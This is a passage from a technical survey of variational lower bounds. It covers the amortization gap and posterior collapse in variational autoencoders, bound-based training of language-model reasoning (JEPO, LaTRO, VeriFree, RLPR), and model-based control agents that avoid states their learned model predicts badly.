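Cremer and colleagues also froze a trained MNIST decoder, which fixed the log-likelihood at −84.70, and trained new encoders with no hidden layers. The total gap was 45.13 nats with simple Gaussians and 13.29 with a flow. Most of the improvement came from the amortization gap, which fell from 43.22 to 12.86. The flow's extra parameters made the encoder more capable and its distributions more flexible, so a gain from a flexible approximation doesn't prove that the simple family was the problem.

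*Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues, 2026) pursues the same goal without a more complicated variational family. It uses a second network to adjust the encoder's parameters for each input. This reduced the amortization gap on synthetic data with known posteriors. It also raised the ELBO on new images, but a higher ELBO could come from either a better encoder or a decoder whose posteriors are easier to approximate.

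In some fields the decoder's parameters have a meaning of their own, so even a slight adaptation to the encoder is unwelcome. Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, study models of how drugs act in different patients, which inform dosing and regulatory decisions. The decoder is a set of scientific equations, and the parameters that maximise the ELBO are generally not those that maximise the likelihood. Their algorithm still trains the encoder on the ELBO, but uses it only to propose values for each patient's hidden variables. It weights these proposals by how well they agree with the model and the data, and updates the model's parameters from the weighted values. Rohleff and Schropp prove that, under their assumptions, the parameters converge to stationary points of the likelihood, where its slope is zero, however well the encoder is trained. A poor encoder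 makes the estimates noisier, but there is no longer any gain from adapting the model to it.

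## Autoencoders that stop using their hidden variables

The image decoders that Cremer and colleagues studied adapted to their encoders but still used their hidden variables. With text, training often produces a decoder whose output doesn't depend on z, which is called posterior collapse. Posterior collapse closes the gap completely. Researchers disagree about whether the evidence lower bound causes this collapse.

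### How the gap reaches zero

A text decoder usually predicts each word from the words before it, so it is a complete language model even without z. If it learns to give a text x the same probability whatever the value of z, then p(x|z) equals p(x), and the true posterior, p(z) p(x|z) / p(x), equals the prior, p(z). Even the simplest encoder can output the prior for every x, so the gap falls to zero, as it did with the new decoder in the coin-flip example.

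Another way of writing the ELBO shows what it costs to use z:

ELBO = E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs x from z. The second, which we can call the information penalty, discourages z from depending on x. This penalty measures the encoder's distance from the prior, whereas the gap measures its distance from the true posterior. In a collapsed model, the penalty and the gap are both zero.

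With an exact encoder, the ELBO equals the log-likelihood no matter how much information z carries, so the ELBO's penalty on that information does not create a bias against using z. An inexact encoder does create a bias, because the ELBO is then lower than the log-likelihood by the gap. A model that uses z then has a higher ELBO than a collapsed model only if its log-likelihood is higher by more than its gap.

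Whether collapse does harm depends on the target. A collapsed model can have an excellent likelihood, but it is useless to researchers who want z to summarise the topic or style of a text. They can't detect this failure from the ELBO, because the ELBO is a bound on the likelihood alone.

Melis and colleagues prove that a collapsed model can describe the data perfectly only if the decoder's structure can express every dependency in the data without z. A decoder that predicts each pixel separately can't do this, because its pixels can depend on each other only through z. This helps explain why collapse is less common in image models. A decoder that predicts each word from all the previous ones can express every dependency without z.

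### The first text models

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) built a variational autoencoder for sentences from recurrent networks that read and write one word at a time. In nearly all their early training runs, the KL term of the loss fell to zero. They suggested that the decoder is sensitive to the random noise in z, so it first learns to predict each word from the previous ones. After that, almost no training signal passes between the decoder and the encoder.

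"Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space" proposed two remedies for decoders that ignore the hidden variable z. KL annealing starts training with a weight of zero on the information cost and gradually raises it to one. Word dropout hides some of the previous words from the decoder, so that it needs z to make good predictions.

With these remedies, the model had a test loss of 101 on a standard collection of news text, of which 2 was information cost. An ordinary language model had a loss of 100. When Bowman and colleagues hid all the previous words, the autoencoder's loss was 125, including an information cost of 15, compared with 135 for a language model under the same restriction. The hidden variables therefore helped a great deal when the decoder was weak, but gave no measurable benefit when it was strong. (The autoencoder's figures are bounds, so its true losses may be slightly lower.)

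### Encoders that fall behind

*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny et al., 2019) proposed that collapse begins when the encoder lags behind the true posterior. Early in training, the decoder starts to use z because this raises the likelihood, and the true posterior moves away from the prior. The encoder is slow to follow, so a gap opens between its approximation and the true posterior. Training can close the gap by improving the encoder or by moving the true posterior back to the prior, where the encoder's approximation still is. If the decoder changes faster than the encoder, the model stops using z.

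To observe this, He and colleagues generated sequences of ten symbols from a known model and trained an autoencoder with a single hidden variable, which let them approximate the true posterior on a fine grid. They plotted 500 sequences at several stages of training, with the mean of the true posterior on the horizontal axis and the mean of the encoder's approximation on the vertical axis. The points would lie on the diagonal if the encoder were accurate, and all at the origin if collapse were complete.

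The points started at the origin and spread out horizontally, but hardly moved vertically. The decoder had begun to use z, but the encoder had not caught up. The points then returned to the origin, so the true posterior moved to match the approximation rather than the reverse.

To fix this, He and colleagues trained the encoder before each decoder update until the ELBO stopped rising, which typically took 30 to 100 encoder updates. They went back to ordinary training when the information in z stopped growing, usually within five passes through the data. In the synthetic test, the points then ended up near the diagonal.

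They also tested the method on Yahoo and Yelp texts and on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. The table gives the estimated log-likelihood of test data, averaged over five runs, with the information cost in brackets.

| Data | Same kind of decoder, no hidden variables | Ordinary autoencoder | Encoder trained harder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo | −328.0 | −329.0 (0.0) | −328.2 (5.6) |
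| Yelp | −358.1 | −358.3 (0.0) | −356.9 (3.4) |
| Omniglot | −89.73 | −89.41 (1.5) | −89.05 (2.5) |

Both text models collapsed completely under ordinary training, and the new schedule prevented this without changing the model or the objective. Likelihood improved on all three datasets, although on Yahoo it only roughly matched a plain language model's. Training took two to four times as long.

The number of encoder updates also mattered. On Yelp, the information cost was 1.1 nats with ten encoder updates per decoder update and 3.6 nats with thirty. When the encoder's learning rate was raised instead, the model still collapsed at up to six times the decoder's rate, and training became unstable at eight times or more. Apparently the encoder has to get close to its best output before the decoder is updated, and larger steps don't achieve that.

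### Collapse at the maximum of the likelihood

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) argue in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that collapse can happen even when the gap does not contribute to it. They study linear decoders, for which both the likelihood and the true posterior have exact formulas.

The simplest case has one observed variable and one hidden variable. The data have mean zero and variance 1, z is standard normal, and the decoder is

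x = w z + noise of variance σ²

The model gives x a variance of w² + σ². If σ² is fixed below 1, the likelihood is highest at w² = 1 − σ², which makes the model's variance equal to that of the data. If σ² is 1 or more, the noise accounts for all the variance, and the best choice is w = 0. The information z carries about x is ½ log[ (w² + σ²) / σ² ].

| Noise variance σ² | Best w² | Information in z (nats) | Average log-likelihood | Gap |
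| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.15 | −1.42 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | −1.42 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.42 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.52 | 0 |

The gap is zero in every row because the true posterior is normal and the encoder can match it exactly. The model still stops using the hidden variable when the noise variance reaches 1, and maximising the exact likelihood would give the same result.

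Lucas and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models with any number of hidden variables, the ELBO has no local maxima that the likelihood lacks. If the bound is loose, rotating the decoder's columns towards right angles tightens it without changing the likelihood, so training can still increase the ELBO.

This shows that collapse doesn't require a loose bound. But a linear model's encoder can represent the true posterior at the best solution, so the result doesn't rule out harm from a loose bound in other models. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2019, but the meta-reviewer asked Lucas and colleagues to be more careful about how much they claimed.

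### A threshold set by the noise

The threshold in the example applies more widely. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) place it where the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance, which is the variance along the direction where the data vary most. They derive it by checking whether a small change to a collapsed model can raise the ELBO.

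The one-dimensional case shows how this works. Let the decoder's average output be az and the encoder's average output be bx, with a and b both close to zero. Compared with full collapse, the ELBO changes by approximately

ab/σ² − a²/(2σ²) − b²/2

If a and b are equal, this is (b²/2)(1/σ² − 1), which is positive only when σ² is below 1. When σ² is above 1, no small change helps.

The formula also describes a lagging encoder. When b is zero, the first term disappears and any use of z by the decoder lowers the ELBO. In the linear model below the threshold, the first term eventually causes the encoder to change too, and training leaves the collapsed state. Lag alone can't keep such a model collapsed permanently, so the lasting collapse that He and colleagues saw must also depend on the nonlinear networks.

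Li and colleagues tested the threshold with nonlinear networks. For synthetic data with a largest eigenvalue of 1, the KL term reached zero at a noise variance of about 1. For small greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, it reached zero near the predicted variance of 23.78. On Fashion-MNIST they instead increased the weight on the KL term, which has the same effect as adding noise, and the model collapsed near the predicted weight of 22.15.

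The derivation considers only small changes, so a larger change could still improve a model whose noise variance is above the threshold. Suppose the noise variance is 1.5, and x is 0 in 99% of cases and otherwise equally likely to be 10 or −10, so that its variance is 1. A decoder that reserves the most extreme 1% of z values for the two outliers has an average log-likelihood about 0.27 nats higher than the collapsed model. With a Gaussian encoder, this decoder can still raise the ELBO by more than 0.18 nats. The criterion also assumes Gaussian noise in the decoder, so it doesn't cover text models.

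Learning the noise variance seems an obvious way to keep the hidden variables in use. If the data have two independent components with variances of 4 and 1, and the model has one hidden variable, the likelihood is highest at a noise variance of 1. The hidden variable then carries 0.69 nats of information about the larger component, whereas it would carry none if the noise variance were fixed at 5.

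This works less reliably in deep networks. Lucas and colleagues trained models of handwritten digits with 200 hidden variables and counted a variable as collapsed if it carried less than 0.01 nats of information for at least 99% of images. With the noise variance fixed at 10, 90% of the variables collapsed. When the model learned the variance, 74% collapsed if the variance started at 10 and 27% if it started at 0.001. This dependence on the starting value suggests that training does not always find the best solution.

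But the highest ELBO came from a starting value of 1, with 48% of the variables collapsed. Some collapsed variables are unnecessary to the model, so the number that collapse is a poor measure of failure.

### Poor local optima and equally good models

Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, blame some collapses on the difficulty of training deep networks. They prove that even a tiny nonlinearity in the decoder can create a collapsed local optimum when perfect reconstruction is possible. Their example has two data points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), one hidden variable, and a decoder that sets small signals to zero. Near collapse, nearly all of the decoder's signal falls below the cutoff. Using the hidden variable then adds a penalty to the loss but barely improves reconstruction, so training in small steps can't find the better solution.

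Dai and colleagues also trained ordinary autoencoders, which have no information cost, on several image datasets. As they added layers, the reconstruction error on the training images first fell and then rose. A deeper network can represent everything that a shallower one can, so the rise must come from training. A variational autoencoder with the same networks would reconstruct at least as badly and learn a large noise variance to account for the errors. Dai and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, there is a finite noise variance at which collapse is better than any given use of z. Poor optimisation can therefore make a model collapse when the data alone would not.

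In other cases, collapse does not reduce the likelihood. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that the true posterior equals the prior exactly when the hidden variable z is non-identifiable, meaning that the likelihood of the data is the same for every value of z.

One of their examples has data in two separate clusters, and z is a label with two possible values. In one solution, each label corresponds to a different cluster. In another, both labels produce the whole dataset, because a flexible network later in the model can create the two clusters by itself. The solutions have equal likelihood, but z is informative only in the first. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) likewise connects collapse to the fact that data don't fully determine hidden factors, even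 in linear models.

Wang and colleagues conclude that collapse arises mainly from the model and the data, not from inference or optimisation. The theorem doesn't establish that much, because it shows what must be true of a collapsed model but not how training produced it, and in the example an equally good solution was available. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that an overly restrictive encoder can collapse while the true posterior remains informative.

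### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to permanently reduce the weight on the KL term, which penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior. When He and colleagues set the weight to 0.2 on Yahoo, the KL term rose to 19.1 nats, but the log-likelihood fell to −332.2, well below that of the collapsed model. In *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2022) explain that methods that weaken this penalty or force the encoder away from the prior can leave "holes", regions where the prior puts probability but the encoder rarely puts any text. The decoder gets little training there, so new text generated from those regions is often poor.

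Annealing restores the true objective by the end of training, but whether it prevents collapse depends on the schedule. On Yahoo, raising the weight over ten passes through the data still produced collapse. Raising it over 100,000 updates gave an information cost of 4.3 nats and a log-likelihood of −327.5, which was better than the log-likelihood from harder encoder training alone. He and colleagues found that the best schedule varied between datasets.

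Wang and colleagues changed the model instead. Their decoder always gives different distributions for different values of z, which rules out exact collapse, but it may still respond only slightly to z. On a sample of Fashion-MNIST, its log-likelihood was −242.3, compared with −248.5 for harder encoder training and −258.8 for an ordinary autoencoder. On a sample of Yahoo texts, z carried much more information (7.2 nats, against 1.6 for harder encoder training and 0 for the ordinary autoencoder). This extra information did not help to predict the text, as the log-likelihood was −519.5, slightly below the −518.6 from harder encoder training. This decoder also takes much more computation to train.

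### Telling the causes apart

These explanations often apply to different cases of collapse. Researchers can tell which explanation applies by finding a version of the same model that uses z and comparing it with the collapsed version on both the ELBO and a tighter estimate of the likelihood. They can look for such a version by, for instance, training the encoder harder or starting from parameters at which z is informative.

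| Best version that uses z, compared with the collapsed one | Cause of the collapse | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher ELBO | Training failure | Dai and colleagues' two data points |
| Higher likelihood but no higher ELBO | The bound | The coin-flip decoder with a crude encoder |
| No higher likelihood | The model | The linear decoder with a noise variance of 1 or more |

The Yelp and Omniglot results from He and colleagues are training failures by this test, because training the encoder harder raised both measures. The Yahoo results show why the search has to be thorough.

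| Training on Yahoo | Log-likelihood | ELBO | Gap | Information cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | −329.0 | −329.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Encoder trained harder | −328.2 | −329.8 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Annealing | −328.6 | −328.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Encoder trained harder, with annealing | −326.7 | −328.4 | 1.7 | 5.7 |

The model in the last row uses z and has a higher ELBO than either collapsed model, so ordinary training had missed a better solution. The first two rows alone would suggest that the bound is to blame, because the collapsed model has a likelihood 0.8 nats worse but, with almost no gap, an ELBO 0.7 nats better. (A separate check of one model of each kind lists the same ELBO for both, so the size of this reversal is uncertain.) All these results are from test texts, while training maximises the ELBO on different texts, so small differences could also reflect how well each model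 generalises.

The search can show that training failed, but it can't prove either of the other causes, because there may be a better version that nobody has found. A tighter approximation tests the bound more directly. He et al. also tried a method that refines the encoder's output separately for each text. With annealing, it used z, had a gap of only 0.6 nats on Yahoo and reached the highest ELBO of all, −327.8. Without annealing, it collapsed almost completely despite the tighter approximation, which again suggests that training was the main cause on this dataset.

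## Language models trained on a lower bound over their own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. Training data often contain only a question and a reference answer, so the reasoning is a hidden variable in the same sense as an autoencoder's z. The variational result therefore applies directly to these policies.

### The bound over reasoning

Let x be a question, a its reference answer and z a chain of reasoning that the model might write. The probability that the model gives the reference answer is an average over its reasoning:

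p(a|x) = E[ p(a|x,z) ], where z comes from p(z|x)

The target, log p(a|x), is the logarithm of an average over z, so samples do not give an unbiased estimate of it. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, instead train on the average of the logarithms, E[ log p(a|x,z) ], which samples can estimate without bias. By Jensen's inequality, this average is a lower bound on the target.

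To find the gap, write Bayes' rule as p(a|x) / p(a|x,z) = p(z|x) / p(z|x,a), take logarithms and average over the model's reasoning:

log p(a|x) − E[ log p(a|x,z) ] = KL( p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x,a) )

The gap is the divergence from the distribution of reasoning before seeing the answer to the distribution after seeing it. It is zero when every chain the model might write gives the reference answer the same probability, because the answer then carries no information about which chain preceded it. This happens when the answer no longer depends on the reasoning, or when the model writes only equally good chains.

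Suppose a model is equally likely to write a good or a bad chain of reasoning, and gives the right answer with probability 0.9 after a good chain and 0.1 after a bad one.

| Model | Target | Bound | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | −0.69 | −1.20 | 0.51 |
| Always writes the good chain | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Ignores its reasoning, right with probability 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Ignores its reasoning, right with probability 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0 |

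The ordinary mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5 and their geometric mean is 0.3, so the target is log 0.5 and the bound is log 0.3. A model that ignores its reasoning therefore improves the bound if it is right more than 30% of the time, but improves the target only if it is right more than 50% of the time.

Tang and colleagues prove that this bound is an ELBO whose encoder is the model's own reasoning distribution. In a variational autoencoder, improving the encoder alone can close the gap. Here the encoder is the policy, so the gap can't shrink unless the policy changes.

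### Training on the bound

Tang and colleagues call their method JEPO, for Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimization. Each update has a reinforcement-learning part, which makes a chain of thought more probable if the reference answer is likely to follow it, and a supervised part, which makes the reference answer more probable after whatever chain the model wrote.

In the example, suppose training can separately adjust how often the model writes the good chain and how often it answers correctly after each chain. The slopes below are with respect to the log-odds of each event.

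| Objective | Writing the good chain | Right answer after the good chain | Right answer after the bad chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bound | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Target | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Both objectives favour better reasoning, but the bound trains the model five times as strongly as the target does to give the right answer after bad reasoning. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a chain of reasoning that concludes there are 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. The supervised part still trains the model to answer 6 after that chain, which they suspect encourages a mismatch between reasoning and answer.

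JEPO's results on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, fit this concern. It worked best with a weight of at most 0.01 on the supervised part, and Tang and colleagues speculate that larger weights make the model memorise answers regardless of its reasoning. With a low weight, JEPO roughly matched reinforcement learning on correctness.

*Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents a related method, LaTRO, which subtracts a KL penalty for reasoning differently from the original model. With the penalty at full strength, the objective is a lower bound on a slightly different target, the log-probability of the reference answer when the original model writes the reasoning and the trained model answers. The trained reasoner can then act as a true encoder. In the example, if the answer probabilities stay fixed, the best reasoner writes the good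 chain 90% of the time. This closes the gap without changing the formal target, but because the trained model uses its own reasoning, it is now right 82% of the time instead of 50%.

Chen and colleagues used a much weaker penalty, with a weight of 0.05 on grade-school maths problems. Accuracy on these problems rose by an average of 12.5 percentage points across three models, though the researchers chose the training checkpoint by its test accuracy, which inflates the result. Accuracy on a set of science questions rose by only about one point. A model they trained with a limit of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) learned to reason more concisely and did much better under that limit. But their method, LaTRO, also penalises unfinished reasoning, so the model's conciseness doesn't suggest that it ignores its reasoning.

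### Rewards based on probability

Zhou and colleagues remove the gap by dropping the logarithm. Their method, VeriFree, rewards a chain with p(a|x,z), whose average over chains is exactly p(a|x). For a single question, this average has the same maximum as the target and gives no extra reward for making chains agree. VeriFree also scales the supervised part by p(a|x,z), so the model learns little from the reference answer after a chain that makes that answer improbable.

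VeriFree raised an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam, from 59.8% to 67.2%. Average response length rose from 613 to 776 tokens. The reward is still based on only one wording of the answer, so Zhou and colleagues trained on answers shorter than seven tokens.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens, which makes the reward less sensitive to one unexpected word. It then subtracts the score that the answer gets with no reasoning and sets negative results to zero, so a chain gets a reward only if it makes the answer more probable. But the subtracted score is the same for every chain on a question, so it mostly cancels when training compares those chains. RLPR doesn't penalise a model for becoming able to answer without reasoning. Across seven benchmarks, it averaged 53.6%, compared with 49.4% for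 VeriFree and 52.6% for training on correctness.

### Short answers and long ones

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards on two models with about three billion parameters each. They estimated the bound from one chain per question and the target from 32. The 32-chain estimate is slightly too low on average, so the difference between the two estimates tends to understate the gap. The results below are for the Llama model on MATH, and log-probabilities are per answer token.

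| Training | Accuracy, most likely tokens | Accuracy, random sampling | Estimated target | Bound | Reasoning length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | not reported | −4.21 | 327 |
| Correctness reward | 42.7% | 41.4% | not reported | −2.63 | 321 |
| Log-probability reward (the bound) | 43.3% | 34.7% | −0.68 | −0.79 | 299 |
| Probability reward (as in VeriFree) | 44.2% | 41.4% | −1.32 | −1.97 | 314 |
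| Supervised, without reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | −0.97 | −0.97 | 5 |

Training on the bound produced a higher log-likelihood and a much smaller gap than training on probability. The model still relied on its reasoning, since a model without any was far less accurate. Its reasoning became shorter during training and then recovered. But the model spread probability over more answers, because a logarithm heavily penalises confident mistakes, and this lowered its accuracy under random sampling.

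The reasoning nearly disappeared when answers were long. These results are for the same model on mathematical proofs, and the reasoning lengths again include about five tokens of formatting.

| Training | Estimated target | Bound | Reasoning length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | not reported | −1.287 | 474 |
| Log-probability reward | −1.112 | −1.112 | 9 |
| JEPO with four chains | −1.110 | −1.110 | 34 |
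| Probability reward | −1.285 | −1.286 | 470 |
| Supervised, without reasoning | −1.113 | −1.113 | 5 |

The log-probability reward closed the gap but raised the target only to the level of supervised training without reasoning. The probability reward hardly changed the model, because the chance of reproducing a whole proof word for word is almost zero.

The loss of reasoning probably isn't posterior collapse caused by the bound, though it looks similar. The nearly unchanged model has an estimated gap of only 0.001 per token, while training raised the bound by 0.175, so closing the gap can explain very little of the gain. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a simpler reason for the loss. The original model predicted the reference proof better straight after the question than after its own reasoning. Among chains for the same question, shorter ones also tended to give the proof a higher log-probability.

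Penalties for short reasoning chains or departures from the original model were meant to preserve the reasoning, but the proofs became less probable. In another attempt, the model was first trained to predict proofs after its own unedited reasoning. This kept the reasoning at about 100 to 200 tokens, but the model predicted proofs no better than one without reasoning.

Better solutions that use reasoning may exist. Tang and colleagues' JEPO predicted proofs better than supervised training did, using models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and about ten times as much training. If reasoning caused that advantage, the collapse in the smaller models was at least partly a training failure.

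### Tighter bounds

JEPO can tighten the bound by sampling n chains and averaging their answer probabilities before taking the logarithm. In the two-chain example, this changes the objective as follows.

| Chains per estimate | Bound | Gap | Accuracy above which ignoring the reasoning raises the bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.20 | 0.51 | 30% |
| 2 | −0.95 | 0.26 | 39% |
| 4 | −0.80 | 0.11 | 45% |
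| 8 | −0.74 | 0.05 | 48% |

As n grows, the accuracy threshold approaches 50%, the level at which ignoring the reasoning would leave the target unchanged. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, increasing n from 1 to 8 gave higher training accuracy for the same amount of change to the model.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues' maths results also allow a direct comparison between the one-chain bound and JEPO's four-chain bound. Both use four sampled chains per question. Each cell gives the one-chain result first, and the gap is always that of the one-chain bound.

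| Model and dataset | Estimated target | Gap | Accuracy, random sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, MATH | −0.72 / −0.79 | 0.11 / 0.44 | 31.8% / 35.9% |
| Qwen, MATH | −0.47 / −0.47 | 0.20 / 0.31 | 36.4% / 42.6% |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | −0.84 / −0.85 | 0.18 / 0.88 | 15.6% / 19.2% |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | −0.59 / −0.61 | 0.10 / 0.35 | 22.3% / 27.1% |

Training on the looser bound produced a smaller gap every time, with a similar log-likelihood and lower sampled accuracy. We would expect this if the one-chain objective pushes a policy towards reasoning and answers for which the bound is tight. However, each setting had only two training runs, and accuracy differed less when the models chose the most likely token at each step.

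Larger values of n make the reinforcement-learning part of the update noisier and require more computation. As with autoencoders, even an exact bound would not reward using the hidden variable for its own sake. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem for a hidden variable that represents a model's strategy, and adds that a model that almost ignores this variable at the start tends to keep doing so.

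Another way to tighten the bound is to train a separate encoder that sees the answer when it writes the reasoning, as in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025). In the two-chain example, an encoder that writes the good chain 90% of the time closes the gap but leaves the target at −0.69. The policy must still learn to reason like the encoder without seeing the answer. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) warns that improving the encoder does not guarantee this. *RAVR* (2025) rewards the encoder's reasoning only to the extent that it helps more than the policy's own.

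### Whether the answer still depends on the reasoning

Neither the chain's length nor the gap measures how much a model's answer depends on its chain. A model can write 200 tokens that have no effect on its answer, and the gap is zero for a model that always writes the good chain, even if its answer depends on that chain.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) use a more direct test in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They stop the chain of reasoning after each token and calculate how probable the model's final answer already is. They then compare each probability with the one after the full chain and average the differences. A score near zero means that the model's answer was effectively fixed before the reasoning began.

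They applied the test to a model they trained with a correctness reward. Across 40 tasks, training generally improved accuracy, but the truncation score fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Training without reasoning worked about as well on tasks where the final reasoning had little effect and was too vague for another model to follow. A correctness reward has no Jensen gap to close, so a similar fall under JEPO would not by itself show that the bound was the cause. Adding the truncation score and a measure of clarity to the reward improved both without reducing accuracy.

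For probability rewards, the closest measurement is in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They found that as reasoning gets longer, the reference answer's probability varies less between chains for the same question and distinguishes less reliably between chains that end in correct and wrong answers. The gap shrinks as this variation does, so longer reasoning can make the bound tighter and the reward less informative. But they compared chains of different lengths, not the same model before and after training. Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after truncation test for JEPO, LaTRO, VeriFree or RLPR, so it remains unknown whether these methods make answers less dependent on reasoning that the model still writes.

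## Control agents that go where their predictions are accurate

Agents that steer robots or vehicles often learn a model of their environment as well as a policy. The model predicts the next state from the current state and action, so the policy can train on simulated experience, which reduces the need for real experience. But the policy may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Some researchers therefore train the policy and the model on one objective that falls when the model is wrong. The policy can then reduce the prediction error by avoiding states where the model is wrong, even if the model never improves.

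### A lower bound on the return

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, derive such an objective by treating the agent's trajectory, its whole sequence of states and actions, as a hidden variable. The target is the logarithm of the expected return, which is the total reward the policy earns in the real environment, with later rewards counting for less. Their method, MnM, gives the policy a modified reward for each step it takes inside the model:

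(1 − γ) log r + log [ p(s′|s,a) / q(s′|s,a) ] + constant

Here r is the ordinary reward, which must be positive, and γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. After action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability p in the real environment and q in the model. For any policy and model, the discounted sum of these modified rewards, averaged over trajectories in the model, never exceeds the target.

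The term log(p/q) penalizes transitions that the model makes too likely. Its average over the model's predictions is the negative of the KL divergence between the model and reality. The agent doesn't know p, so MnM trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones and estimates the penalty from the classifier's output. The bound is guaranteed only if the classifier is optimal.

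A task with a single decision shows how the bound behaves. The agent chooses between a risky option, which gives a reward of 10 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe option, which always gives a reward of 4.

| Option | Model | Log of average reward, the target | Bound | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky | Accurate | 1.70 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Risky | Best for the bound | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0 |
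| Safe | Accurate | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |

With an accurate model, the safe option has the higher bound, so training would choose it even though the risky option pays 5.5 on average. The policy would move to where the bound is tight, and the target would fall, as happened with the coin-flip decoder. By contrast, the model that maximises the bound gives the payoff of 10 a probability of 91% instead of 50%. This closes the gap between the bound and the target, so the policy takes the risky option, which is the better one.

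In general, the best model multiplies the real probability of each trajectory by its return and rescales the results to sum to one. This makes it optimistic, and therefore inaccurate, except in environments without randomness. The penalty keeps this optimism from inflating the objective. Without it, the risky option would appear to return 9.2 on average. In longer tasks, the simple bound can stay loose even with the best model. Eysenbach and colleagues derive a version that becomes tight, but they have no algorithm for training on it.

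"Mismatched No More" tested its method, MnM, on a ten-by-ten grid where random moves replaced half of the agent's actions. The learned model predicted that these moves would lead towards the goal more often than they really did, and the policy learned faster than one trained by a standard method with the correct model. The paper also compared MnM with an earlier method, VMBPO, whose objective is an upper bound on the return and favours variable outcomes. In one small task, wind knocked the agent out of the most rewarding state half the time. The VMBPO agent still headed for that state, while the MnM agent chose a calmer one with a higher average reward.

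### Walls that the model cannot represent

In another experiment, the agent had to cross a 15-by-15 grid with obstacles. Eysenbach and colleagues deliberately limited the model to making the same predictions for every cell in a three-by-three block. If a block contained part of a wall, the model averaged the blocked and open cells, so it predicted that the agent would sometimes pass through the wall.

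Without the penalty, the policy tried to walk through the wall and never reached the goal. With it, the policy avoided the obstacles and reached the goal by another route. The model was still just as wrong about walls, but its errors no longer mattered because the policy had stopped visiting the blocks where they occurred. In this case, changing the policy reduced the error it encountered and improved the true return.

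This worked because a good route existed through cells that the model predicted well. Near a wall, the model gives some probability to impossible moves, which makes the exact penalty infinite, so the researchers had to smooth the classifier's output to keep the penalty finite. If the only route to the goal had passed through a badly modelled block, the exact objective would have kept the policy away from the goal, however large the reward.

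### The conflict with exploration

When Eysenbach and colleagues tested an early version of MnM on simulated robots with continuous movements, the penalty significantly reduced performance on a task that required a robot arm to open a drawer. The penalty discourages an agent from visiting states that its model predicts badly, whereas many exploration methods reward those visits because the agent can learn most there.

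Suppose a familiar door leads to a reward of 5. An unfamiliar door leads to a reward of 8 but carries a penalty of 4, which would vanish after ten visits as the model learned. The agent compares 5 with 8 − 4 = 4 and keeps using the familiar door, so the model never learns about the unfamiliar one. The penalty doesn't distinguish errors that more experience would correct from errors that the model can never correct. This objection doesn't apply in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent can't collect more data.

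For the robot tasks, the researchers therefore trained the policy on the ordinary reward and kept only the new method for training the model. This version roughly matched a leading method, MBPO, on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks. However, its objective is no longer a lower bound. The model was also still optimistic. In one task, it predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it.

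Other results suggest that a penalty can work alongside exploration. *Simplifying Model-Based RL* (Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy, a model and a compact representation of the state on one objective. It kept the penalty but gave it a weight of 0.1 instead of the theoretical 1, which slightly improved the results. Removing the penalty made learning less stable, especially on two locomotion tasks. The method also performed well with other weights, so the small weight may not be the main reason for the difference from MnM. Another possible reason is that the model had to predict only the compact representation, which training could make more predictable.

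### A price for each bit of information

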